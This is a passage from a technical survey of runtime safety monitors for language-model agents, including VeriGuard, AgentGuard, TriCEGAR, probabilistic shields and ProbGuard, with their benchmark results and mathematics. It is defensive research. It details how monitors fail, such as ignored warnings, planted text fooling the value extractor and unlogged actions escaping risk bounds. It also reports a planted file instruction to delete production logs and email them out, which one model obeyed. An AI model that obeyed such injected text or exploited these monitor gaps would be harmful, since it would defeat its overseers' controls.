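The two arguments are the number of recipients with company addresses and the number with other addresses. The `Requires` lines contain the precondition, which must hold when the monitor calls the function. Here, the counts can't be negative and there must be at least one recipient. The `Ensures` line is the postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. If there is an outside recipient, the result must be false, meaning that the monitor refuses the e-mail. Logicians write the claim to be proved as a Hoare triple,

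$$\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$$

which means that if the precondition $P$ holds before the code $C$ runs, the postcondition $Q$ holds afterwards.

Nagini proves that if `outside` is greater than zero, then `outside == 0` is false, so the function returns false. This proof covers an e-mail with any number of recipients, without trying out different numbers. If the model had written `outside <= 1` in the last line, the proof would fail because the function would allow one outside recipient.

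### Checking an action at runtime

When the agent proposes an action, a language model reads the agent's input, its output and any available context, and extracts the values the function needs. The function then computes the verdict from those values.

Miculicich and colleagues tested five ways of responding to a violation, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. They used Agent Security Bench (ASB), on which Shi and colleagues had also tested Progent. The figures are averages over four kinds of attack.

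| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Warn the agent so that it can plan again | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Warn the agent and block the call | 0% | 63.3% |

A warning preserves most of the agent's usefulness, but the agent can ignore it. When the attacker's text was in material the agent read, 33.3% of attacks succeeded despite the warning. AgentSpec's `llm_self_examine` has a similar risk.

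### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The main experiment compared VeriGuard with several other defences on ASB. The strongest of these was GuardRail, in which a language model gets the same information as VeriGuard but judges compliance directly, without policy code. Both reduced successful attacks to 0% for all four agent models, so the table instead shows how many tasks the agents completed under attack.

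| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | With GuardRail | With VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

(The completion rates are recalculated from the results for each kind of attack. Three of the published averages are about five points lower than those results imply: GuardRail with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 without a defence.)

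Proved code therefore stopped no more attacks than a model's direct judgement. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models can already detect violations, and that blocking only the agent's harmful actions is harder. VeriGuard did this better for every model, but the proof may not be the reason. When VeriGuard only blocked tool calls, the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 44.6% of tasks, slightly fewer than with GuardRail. Adding the warning raised this to 63.3%. If GuardRail blocked calls without letting the agent plan again, adding the same warning to GuardRail might close much of the gap.

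The researchers also added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The first draft of the policy reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to 9.97%, and the remaining steps before formal verification reduced it to 0%. Verification had no successful attacks left to prevent, so the experiment provides no evidence that the proof improves security beyond what generation and testing achieve. A proof might still catch mistakes that ASB's attacks don't trigger. To measure that, researchers could plant errors in policy functions that pass their tests and count how many the verifier finds.

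Two other benchmarks measure whether a monitor judges requests correctly. On EICU-AC, which concerns access to health records, VeriGuard was right in every case with each of three models. An earlier system, GuardAgent, had already reached 98.7%, so there was little room for improvement. On Mind2Web-SC, which concerns actions on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of the violations, but about 9% of its interventions were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 98.4% for AGrail, which uses a language model as the checker and builds up a memory of security checks. The figures for the other systems come from earlier papers.

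These results would be hard to reproduce. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) left VeriGuard out of the experiments in *NOMOS* because VeriGuard's developers had released no code and had used different benchmarks.

### A proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the model turns the e-mail request into the statement "if no recipient has a company address, refuse". This is correct for an e-mail with one recipient. With the same precondition as before, the last two lines of the function become:

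```python
    Ensures(Implies(company == 0, not Result()))
    return company > 0
```

Nagini accepts this function because `company > 0` is false when `company` is zero. If the agent proposes to send the merger plans to one colleague and one outsider, both counts are 1, so the function returns true and the agent sends the plans to both. The proof is valid, but the user wanted a different rule.

The original function, which refuses every e-mail with an outside recipient, also satisfies the new postcondition. An e-mail with no company recipients must have an outside one, so the function refuses it. The verifier therefore accepts both the right code and the wrong code. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier even accepts a specification consisting only of "ensures true", which requires nothing.

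Testing would expose the mistake if one of the tests had a mixed list of recipients, since the two functions always agree on an e-mail with a single recipient. But the model that writes the tests works from the same list of requirements, so if that list already contains the misreading, a test with mixed recipients may treat the wrong verdict as correct.

VeriGuard's clarification step is a more direct remedy, since it could raise the question of whether all recipients must belong to the company. In the published prompts, however, a model answers such questions itself, inferring what the user wants mainly from the request. This records the assumptions, but a wrong one remains unless someone reads the list and objects. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the translation into formal conditions can go wrong, and that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking those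 conditions.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a later system that, like VeriGuard, proves its policy-checking code against a specification and needs a person to confirm that the specification matches the written policy. Having a person check the specification instead of the code makes sense when the code is long and the specification is short. In the e-mail example, both are one line long, and a user who would overlook the error in the code could easily overlook it in the postcondition.

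A correct function can also receive incorrect values. If the outsider's address is in the blind copy field and the extracting model misses it, `outside` is zero and the function allows the e-mail. The extracting model also reads the agent's context, so planted text saying that the outsider's address belongs to the company might have the same effect. The proof doesn't rule out either error, because it covers only what the function does with the values it gets. *CAPE* (2025), which describes a different system with a similar extraction step, reports an error rate of 3.2% for frontier models.

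A monitor can avoid some of these errors by reading the recipients directly from the tool call, as Progent and Cedar do, but it still needs a model to determine values that require judgement.

### How accurately models translate requirements

Much of the later evidence comes from programming problems, where researchers can test a specification on inputs with known answers. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal specifications, instead of solutions, for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. They turned each specification into a program and ran it on the site's official tests and on inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid input and correct output and rejected all the others.

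The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. The other frontier models succeeded on 51.1% to 57.8%, and the open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed on problems they could solve in ordinary code. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that a translation is right.

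Agreement among several attempts by the same model is not much better. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, describe the task of finding the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returning -1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, five were correct and eight made the same mistake of allowing -1 even when such a position existed. Choosing the most common version would therefore select the mistaken one. A program that stops its search too early and returns -1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 would then pass verification, although the correct answer is 1 (counting positions from zero).

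Dai and colleagues had the model write each specification in two deliberately different formal languages, and accepted it only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. This raised the share of correct specifications. But on the harder of their two benchmarks, the method accepted specifications for fewer than 9% of the tasks, and only 50% to 64% of those passed all the tests. They used small, cheap models, so stronger ones would probably do better. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with 150 of 188 generated specifications logically equivalent to the reference versions. In 16 of the other 38 cases, the reference was wrong.

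Contest problems define inputs and outputs precisely, which company policies rarely do. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent into Cedar. Software checked the result for syntax errors and contradictions, and a language model judged whether it matched the policy's text. Other researchers had programmed 23 of the 88 rules by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks with those hand-written safeguards, the Cedar policies blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

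They interpret the high block rate as a sign that their policies cover more of the text, but a policy that refused every change would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. The runs were recordings, so the agent couldn't correct its behaviour after a refusal. The experiment can't show whether the Cedar rules match the written policy or whether an agent could work under them.

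Yu and colleagues measured the defects by having Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, extract rules from the airline and shop policies of τ²-Bench. As written, 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop could not work properly. For instance, the model turned the instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. A frontier model made the same kinds of errors. Software could find all of these errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, without a theorem prover.

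These comparisons couldn't detect a rule that meant the opposite of what was intended. Given a telecom company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, the model wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded runs in which an agent without a monitor had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. If VeriGuard's model made the same mistake in the formal conditions, Nagini would prove that the code enforced the ban.

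Replaying rules this way works only if the recordings contain enough legitimate uses of the tool, and Palumbo and colleagues' recordings had too few legitimate cancellations. A replay designed to find excessive refusals also can't reveal rules that the model left out. When Yu and colleagues enforced their extracted rules for the shop, 40 of the agent's 582 changes still broke the policy, according to a separate set of hand-written rules. Of those 40 changes, 21 broke one of two clauses for which the model had produced no rule.

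## AgentGuard: a Markov decision process learned while the agent runs

Unlike the rule systems described so far, the monitor in *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) estimates how a run is likely to end. The monitor records the agent's steps, builds a Markov decision process (MDP) from them, and recalculates the chances of success and failure while the agent works.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani explains how it works and how it could help one existing agent, but reports no measurements, so there is no evidence yet that it makes an agent safer.

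### From log entries to an MDP

A developer first writes a configuration file that lists the agent's states, its actions and the properties to check. The developer chooses the states by hand, for example "collecting information" or "tests passed". Each time the agent uses a tool, a line added to its code reports the old state, the action and the new state to AgentGuard.

AgentGuard counts these reports. If $C(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of times this led to state $s'$, the estimated probability is

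$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}$$

For instance, if the agent has run the tests 40 times and they passed 10 times, the model gives them a 25% chance of passing. The estimate changes with each new report.

A background thread periodically translates the MDP into PRISM's input language and has the model checker Storm calculate the listed properties. AgentGuard prints the results and, if a value crosses a threshold, can run a callback function supplied by the developer, for example to alert a person or stop the agent. Koohestani's design includes a dashboard for the people overseeing the agent.

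AgentGuard observes actions but doesn't screen them before they take effect. Each report includes the new state, so it arrives after the action has changed that state, and the agent may take further steps while Storm is calculating.

### Three questions about a program-repair agent

Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which uses a language model to fix bugs in software. It has 14 tools, including one that searches the code and one that writes a fix. Its states in the configuration file would include "understand the bug", "collect information", "try to fix the bug", and two final states for success and failure. The concern is that RepairAgent can waste effort by getting into loops, exploring aimlessly or putting a lot of work into fixes that are unlikely to succeed.

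Koohestani suggests three queries, each with a practical use. But Storm's answers don't quite mean what he takes them to mean:

| Query | Koohestani's reading | What Storm calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability of success | How likely the agent is to fix the bug | The chance of a fix if the agent always made the best choice |
| Minimum expected number of steps | How long the repair will take, with a very high value suggesting a loop | The average number of steps if the agent always made the fastest choice |
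| Maximum probability of never writing a fix | How likely the agent is to produce no fix | The chance of no fix if the agent avoided writing one as far as it could |

The difference can be large. In Koohestani's example, once the agent has a hypothesis about the bug, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose that it goes on to fix the bug in 40% of cases after a search and in 80% of cases after looking for similar calls. Its own chance of success is then

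$$0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.5$$

The maximum is 0.8, because the best strategy is to always look for similar calls. The agent's actual habits do not affect this figure. An operator who takes 0.8 as a forecast may leave the agent running when stepping in would be better.

The second query has a similar problem with loops. Suppose the agent can either read more code, which leaves it in the same state, or write a fix, which works half the time and otherwise returns it to that state. The fastest strategy, always writing a fix, takes two steps on average. An agent that reads nine times out of ten needs 20 steps on average, and one that only reads never finishes. The query returns the minimum, two steps, for all three, so it can't reveal a loop that comes from the agent's own choices, though it can reveal an obstacle that no choice avoids, such as tests that nearly always fail.

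In the same example, the maximum probability of never writing a fix is 100%, because one possible strategy is to read forever. The maximum would be the same for an agent that always wrote a fix immediately.

To forecast what this particular agent will do, AgentGuard would need a Markov chain that includes how often the agent chooses each action. AgentGuard's counts already contain that information. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that learns such a chain before deployment.

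The maximum is more useful for assessing dangers. If the developer has declared some states unsafe, the maximum probability of reaching one is an upper limit on the risk, even if a prompt injection changes which actions the agent chooses. This holds if the model contains all the agent's actions and the correct probabilities of their outcomes.

### Few runs and untried actions

A model learned from a short log often fails to meet that condition. Suppose a tool leads to an unsafe state in 20% of calls, and the agent has used it three times. There is a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) that all three calls were safe, in which case the estimated risk is zero. If the agent had instead used it only once, and that call led to an unsafe state, the estimated risk would be 100%.

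Taking a maximum can make such errors worse, because it selects the highest estimate. If the agent has looked for similar function calls only once, and fixed the bug afterward, the model gives that action a 100% success rate. The maximum probability of success in that state is then also 100%, however badly the other actions have done.

Actions that the agent has never tried are a bigger problem. An MDP built only from observed frequencies leaves them out, so the maximum over all strategies covers only strategies made up of logged actions. If an agent has never deleted a file, the calculation doesn't include the risk of deletion. A prompt injection may make the agent take such an action, so even this worst-case bound can underestimate the risk.

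Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, demonstrated this in a simulated file system. They logged 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that made authorised changes and never took a route that could lead to harm. An MDP that treated the logged frequencies as exact gave a maximum risk of zero. They repeated the experiment 200 times, and each time an adversarial agent caused harm despite that result.

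### TriCEGAR: states learned from traces

AgentGuard also depends on which states the developer lists. If "collecting information" covers both an agent that has found the faulty line and one that hasn't, the model averages their chances of success. Writing a more detailed list takes work, and the developer has to revise it when the agent changes.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a decision tree learned from traces. At each tool call, the monitor saves a snapshot of selected variables, such as the number of steps so far or whether the tests have passed. The tree sorts each snapshot by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each endpoint of the tree is an abstract state. Developers still select the variables, but they don't write the questions.

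The software chooses the test that best separates snapshots according to the tool the agent used next. It measures the uncertainty about the next tool by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of snapshots followed by tool $a$. Suppose that the agent saved its changes to the project after five of ten snapshots and ran the tests after the other five. The entropy is then 1 bit. If the agent saved its changes only when the tests had passed, the test "have the tests passed?" separates the two groups completely and reduces the entropy to zero. A test that left both groups evenly mixed would gain nothing.

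This needs no human labels, but it separates states by what the agent does next, which isn't always what matters for safety. If an agent uses the same deletion tool on temporary files and on customer records, the next tool is the same in both cases, so the tree might merge a harmless state with a dangerous one.

Refinement is supposed to correct states that are too coarse. The "CEGAR" in the name stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established software verification method that *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extended to MDPs. The method starts with a coarse model and looks for a violation of the property being checked. If the real system can't behave that way, the violation is spurious, and the method splits the states that caused it. It then checks the refined model and repeats until it has either proved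 the property or found a real violation.

TriCEGAR's version compares a violation with the logged traces and treats it as spurious if its steps don't appear in them. This is a weaker criterion, because a sequence that has never occurred may still be possible. The prototype learns the first tree, builds the MDP and passes it to Storm, but it doesn't include the refinement loop, which Koohestani and colleagues leave to future work.

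The prototype uses Storm to compute the minimum probability of failure, and the paper suggests warning the developer when this exceeds a threshold. The minimum is the probability of failure if the agent always makes the safest choice. In the earlier example of a single decision, where action A had a 10% risk and action B a 40% risk, the minimum is 10%, so a monitor with a 20% threshold would give no warning even if the agent always chose B. When a warning does occur, it means that even the safest strategy in the model is too risky. The maximum would be better for early warnings.

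TriCEGAR also looks for unusual runs. For each run, it adds up the logarithms of the transition probabilities,

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \hat{P}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

and raises an alarm if the total is much lower than in earlier runs of the same length. These probabilities concern the result of each action, not how often the agent chooses it. An agent that suddenly starts using a rare tool would not stand out if the tool gave its usual results.

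Koohestani and colleagues tested this part on file operations. They generated 1,000 normal traces at random, and another 1,000 with anomalies such as extreme lengths, unbalanced numbers of reads and writes, or malformed file paths. The monitor detected abnormal lengths and unbalanced reads and writes, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates. The traces were synthetic and the anomalies were not necessarily harmful, so the test provides little evidence about safety.

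### Shielding: blocking actions by their risk

AgentGuard and TriCEGAR use the MDP to raise alarms, but a system can also use it to decide which actions to block. This idea, called shielding, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The program tries many actions more or less at random, and some may be disastrous.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) calculate a shield in advance from a safety property and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the environment as an opponent in a game, able to respond in any way the model allows. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, however the environment responds. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must block any action that would make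 a fall unavoidable. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

This guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment might do. The method also ignores probabilities, so it blocks an action that has even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an unsafe state. If every action carries some risk, no safe strategy exists.

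Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use an MDP and allow some risk. For each action $a$, Storm calculates the risk $r(a)$ of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes $a$ and then makes the safest choices. The shield allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le \min_b r(b)$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If A has a risk of 10% and B of 40%, the shield blocks B.

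Because the limit is relative, the safest action is always available. But if the safest action has a 60% risk, the shield also allows one with a 90% risk. Jansen and colleagues describe a stricter version, which assumes the agent makes the worst choices after each action and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. This version bounds the risk whatever the agent does later, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

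They tested the relative version on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the unsafe event is being caught by a ghost. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield increased the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. The share rose from 4% to 40% with two ghosts in a larger maze, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts, the program won no games with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Looking further ahead would have taken more computation, and errors in the learned model would have accumulated.

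### Small risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row, and each time it can be careful, with a 2% risk, or quick, with a 6% risk. The total risk should not exceed 10%. If the agent is quick the first time and careful the second, the total is 7.9%, so a shield that assumes safe choices afterwards allows the first quick action. At the second decision, being quick adds only 6%, so the shield allows that too. Together, the two quick actions have a risk of

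$$1 - 0.94^2 = 0.116$$

or 11.6%. To keep to the limit, the shield would have to take into account the risk that the agent has already run.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that even a shield with a complete memory faces a dilemma. In a version of their example, a coin toss puts the agent in one of two situations, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action only after heads is within the limit, but one that would choose it after either result is certain to fail.

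After heads, both agents choose the fatal action, and the shield cannot observe what they would have done after tails. If it blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that obeys the limit, but if it allows the action after both heads and tails, it lets the second agent exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that in general no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of harm and leave alone every agent that respects it. A designer has to decide in advance when an agent may take the permitted risk, for example by allowing the fatal action only after heads.

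### Shields for language-model agents

Shields are still uncommon even in reinforcement learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of adding them to existing software, and offers a toolchain based on Storm. *DreamGuard* (2026), one of several variants tried that year for language-model agents, replaces the explicit MDP with a neural network that predicts the risk of each proposed action and allows, holds or blocks it. This avoids having to define states, but Storm can't check the result because it needs an explicit model.

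*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the game against the environment, without probabilities. Language models translate a company's written procedures into temporal logic, and software turns the result into a game that shows which tool calls would make compliance impossible. In one example, an agent must check the distance before it books a business trip. If it tries to book first, the shield blocks the call and advises it to check the distance. Anand and colleagues report that small open models with this shield followed procedures better than larger commercial models without it. As with VeriGuard, the translation may be wrong, and they acknowledge that their tests don't prove it captures every requirement.

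Baheri and Wei's shield is closest to the probabilistic kind, and it deals directly with untried actions. Instead of one estimated probability for each result, it uses a range that depends on the amount of data. For a single action that is either safe or harmful, the highest risk in the range is

$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of harmful results, $n$ is the number of observations and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 100 harmless calls still allow for a risk of 14%, and 10,000 allow for 1.4%. If there are too few observations, the shield treats any result the developer has listed as possible. It then assumes the worst probabilities in these ranges and the worst choices by the agent, and removes permissions until the risk for the whole task is below the limit. One action, handing control to a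 person, is always available, so the agent never gets stuck.

In the simulated file system, this shield reduced the adversarial agent's success from 100% to 0%. It blocked about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and action. A simpler rule that blocked any combination seen fewer than ten times was equally safe but blocked about 77.

Baheri and Wei then tested the same shield on small open language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In about a quarter of the runs, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the 7-billion-parameter model at its most predictable setting obeyed in 31 of 39 attacked runs. With the shield, it caused no harm and completed as many tasks as before (55.3%). The shield raised a 3-billion-parameter model's task completion from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the shield refused an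 action, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. None of the 1,050 shielded runs, which included 150 by the scripted agent, ended in harm.

The guarantee covers any agent that acts only through the shield, so a developer can switch to a new language model without recalculating the guarantee. But it applies only if the developer's list of possible results is complete and the predicates capture everything relevant about the past. The file system had six actions, including handing over control, and the researchers chose predicates that recorded the steps leading to harm. An agent with an ordinary shell can run countless commands, so a developer would first have to sort them into a manageable number of groups without putting a dangerous command in a harmless one.

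A statistical test on logs can detect some missing predicates. When Baheri and Wei removed the predicate that recorded whether the agent had confirmation, the test found that the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one in 4 of the 7 combinations with enough data. It found no such dependence with all the predicates in place. This can't prove that the predicates are sufficient, because the test covered only combinations that occurred in the logs and only one step back.

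## ProbGuard: intervening before a predicted violation

AgentSpec's pouring rule stops the household robot when it is already holding a full mug of water over the laptop. For some hazards, waiting until the last moment doesn't work. Suppose a robot making dinner puts a pot of water on the stove, then goes to the front porch to fetch a package. Under the safety rule, it must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Once the ten minutes are over, there is no action left to block, because the violation is the robot's absence from the kitchen. A monitor has to act while the robot can still go back, switch the stove off remotely or ask a person for help.

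The example comes from *ProbGuard*, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, who also developed AgentSpec, and their colleague Wei. Their monitor learns a Markov chain from records of earlier runs, uses it to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. They released the first version in August 2025 as Pro2Guard, and the latest is on the programme of ASE, a software engineering conference, in October 2026.

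Wang and colleagues argue that rule-based monitors such as AgentSpec act only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. That is a little too harsh, because a developer can write a rule that acts earlier. AgentSpec's driving rule, for example, increases the following distance when the vehicle in front is still several metres away. But the developer has to know which early signs lead to a violation and how soon to act on them, which ProbGuard aims to learn from data.

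### Predicates, abstract states and counts

A domain expert first chooses predicates and specifies which combinations of them are unsafe. For the stove rule, three predicates would be enough: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for more than ten minutes. ProbGuard turns each moment of a run into a list of truth values, such as (1, 0, 0) for a robot that has just left the kitchen with the stove on. This step, called predicate abstraction, discards all other details, such as what is in the pot and why the robot left.

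Three predicates give eight combinations. The expert excludes two of them because a robot in the kitchen can't also have been away for more than ten minutes. One of the remaining six abstract states is unsafe.

The expert also declares which transitions between states are possible. In the driving experiments, for example, a car that has crashed can't then reach its destination. If ProbGuard records the kitchen robot's state every minute, the robot can't go directly from "in the kitchen" to "away for more than ten minutes".

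ProbGuard then counts transitions in the recorded runs. In the paper's diagram of the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 times the next state was one with the stove on. The estimated probability of this transition is 31/184, or 16.85%. (The paper uses the same fraction for another example, about a fork in a microwave, so it is best read as an illustration rather than a measurement.)

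ProbGuard's counts record only changes of state, whereas AgentGuard's also record the action. The chain therefore forecasts what will happen if the agent behaves as it normally does, and ProbGuard works with any controller, as long as the monitor can observe the sequence of states.

### Smoothing

Some possible transitions may never occur in the recorded runs. A plain count would give them a probability of zero, and the model would treat them as impossible. ProbGuard avoids this with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the expert has declared possible:

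$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times state $s_j$ followed state $s_i$, $n_i$ is the number of recorded transitions out of $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $s_i$. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which adds one to the count of every possible transition. Transitions that the expert has ruled out keep a probability of zero.

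Smoothing makes little difference when there is plenty of data. The fraction 31/184, for example, would only rise to about 17%. But it can matter a great deal when data is sparse. Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on, and the only switch is on the stove itself. Three states can follow: the robot is still away, it is back in the kitchen, or it has exceeded the ten minutes. In 30 recorded visits to this state (the counts are invented), the robot stayed away 25 times, came back 5 times and never exceeded the limit. Smoothing changes the probabilities to 26/33, 6/33 and 1/33, so exceeding the limit now has a probability of about 3% at each step, even though it was never recorded.

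That figure reflects the amount of data rather than the robot's behavior. With 300 visits and still no violation, the same calculation would give 1/303, or 0.3%. The 3% estimate could also be too low. If the true probability were 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing no violation in 30 visits. If the expert wrongly declares a transition impossible, smoothing can't correct the mistake, because the model will give that transition a probability of zero unless someone changes the declaration.

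### From the model to an alert

ProbGuard sends the finished chain to the model checker PRISM, with a query of this form:

```
P=? [ G !unsafe ]
```

`G` means "always" and `!` means "not", so PRISM calculates the probability that the run, starting from its current state, never reaches an unsafe state. The threshold θ is the minimum acceptable value of this probability. One passage in *ProbGuard* instead describes θ as the maximum acceptable probability of a violation, but this doesn't fit the driving results, where a higher θ makes the monitor warn earlier, as it should if θ is the required probability of staying safe.

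In the paper's stove example, the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard raises an alert. The invented counts above give the same estimate. If the danger ends when the robot returns to the kitchen, the probability $x$ that it ever exceeds the limit satisfies

$$x = \tfrac{26}{33}\,x + \tfrac{1}{33}$$

so $x = 1/7$, and the probability of staying safe is 6/7, or about 0.86. The robot has never exceeded the limit in any recorded run, so the whole 14% risk comes from smoothing. With 300 visits in the same proportions, the estimate would be 0.98 and the monitor would stay silent. Erring towards caution when data is short is a reasonable choice, but a developer who sees an alert at 0.86 can't tell from the number alone whether it comes from recorded accidents or from a lack of records.

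The query also has no time limit. Smoothing gives every possible transition at least a small probability, so if an unsafe state remains reachable, a robot that never finishes its work will eventually reach one in the model, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero however careful it is. The model therefore needs a final state for completed tasks, or the query must cover a limited number of steps, which Wang and colleagues also allow.

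With LangChain, ProbGuard evaluates the state after each action returns its result. AgentSpec can check a proposed action before the tool runs, but ProbGuard evaluates only the current state, not the action the agent will take next. If a single step leads from an apparently safe state to an accident, ProbGuard records the accident without having issued a warning.

### Deadlines

The three predicates record only whether the ten minutes are over, not how long the robot has been away. The estimate is therefore the same after one minute as after nine, although the danger is greater after nine. The first version of the paper listed deadlines as something its Markov chains could not handle. The latest version partly solves this by adding a countdown to the state.

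The countdown is a small automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. It handles rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow within $K$ steps". The automaton is idle while nothing is due. When A happens without B, it starts counting down from $K$. If B happens in time, it becomes idle again; otherwise, it enters a violation state and stays there. ProbGuard combines this automaton with the learned chain, so that each state of the combined model contains both the situation and the remaining time. The deadline then becomes the ordinary safety property that the automaton never enters the violation state.

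Wang and colleagues use the countdown for traffic laws, one of which requires a car to start moving within 100 time units after the light turns green, if no pedestrian or other vehicle has priority. The same method would work for the stove. Suppose a robot outside the kitchen has a 30% chance of returning in any given minute. With ten minutes left, the chance that it will be late is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so the probability of staying safe is 0.97. With six minutes left, the chance of being late is 11.8%, and the probability of staying safe falls to 0.88. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 therefore raises the alert while the robot still has six minutes to return.

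As printed, the definition of the countdown allows one step too many. The automaton reaches zero at the deadline but enters the violation state only at the next step, and a response at that step still counts as on time. The extra step hardly matters when the limit is 100 steps, but it matters more for a rule in the paper's first version that gives a car two steps to slow down when it approaches a stop line and the light is yellow.

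### Stopping the robot or warning it

Wang and colleagues leave the choice of intervention to the developer. In their household experiments, which use safety rules based on SafeAgentBench, they tried either ending the run or adding a warning to the language model's input, which they call re-prompting. The warning names the safety rule, describes the state that triggered it and gives the estimated risk, so that the model can change its plan.

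| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | about 59% |
| Stop the run at θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 14.07% | 47.74% |

(The completion rate without a monitor follows from the statement that re-prompting kept 80.4% of it.)

Stopping the robot reduced unsafe runs by 94%, but also reduced completed tasks by 82%. Without a monitor, the completion and unsafe rates add up to 100%, so the researchers seem to have counted each run as either completed or unsafe. With stopping, 87% of runs were neither. Prevented accidents can account for only 38 of these 87 percentage points. The other 49 are runs that the robot would have completed safely, so most of the interruptions were probably false alarms.

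The warning was a better compromise. In every 100 runs, it prevented about 27 unsafe runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by about 12. Stopping prevented another 11 unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by a further 37. That might be worthwhile to prevent a hazard such as a house fire, but not a broken mug.

The model can ignore the added text, as it can with VeriGuard's warnings. One in seven runs still became unsafe, which would be unacceptable for many uses. VeriGuard removed this weakness by also blocking the offending tool call, and ProbGuard could do the same for hazards that a single action completes. It could warn the model when the predicted risk is high, and an AgentSpec rule could block the final step if the model continued.

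AgentSpec's hand-written rules did better in their own household test, preventing every hazardous task but causing about one in thirteen safe tasks to fail. The two experiments used different tasks and counted success differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the results suggest that prediction is the wrong tool when a hazard consists of one recognisable action, such as pouring water onto a laptop. A rule can trigger on that action alone, without interrupting safe runs.

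### Warning times and false alarms on the road

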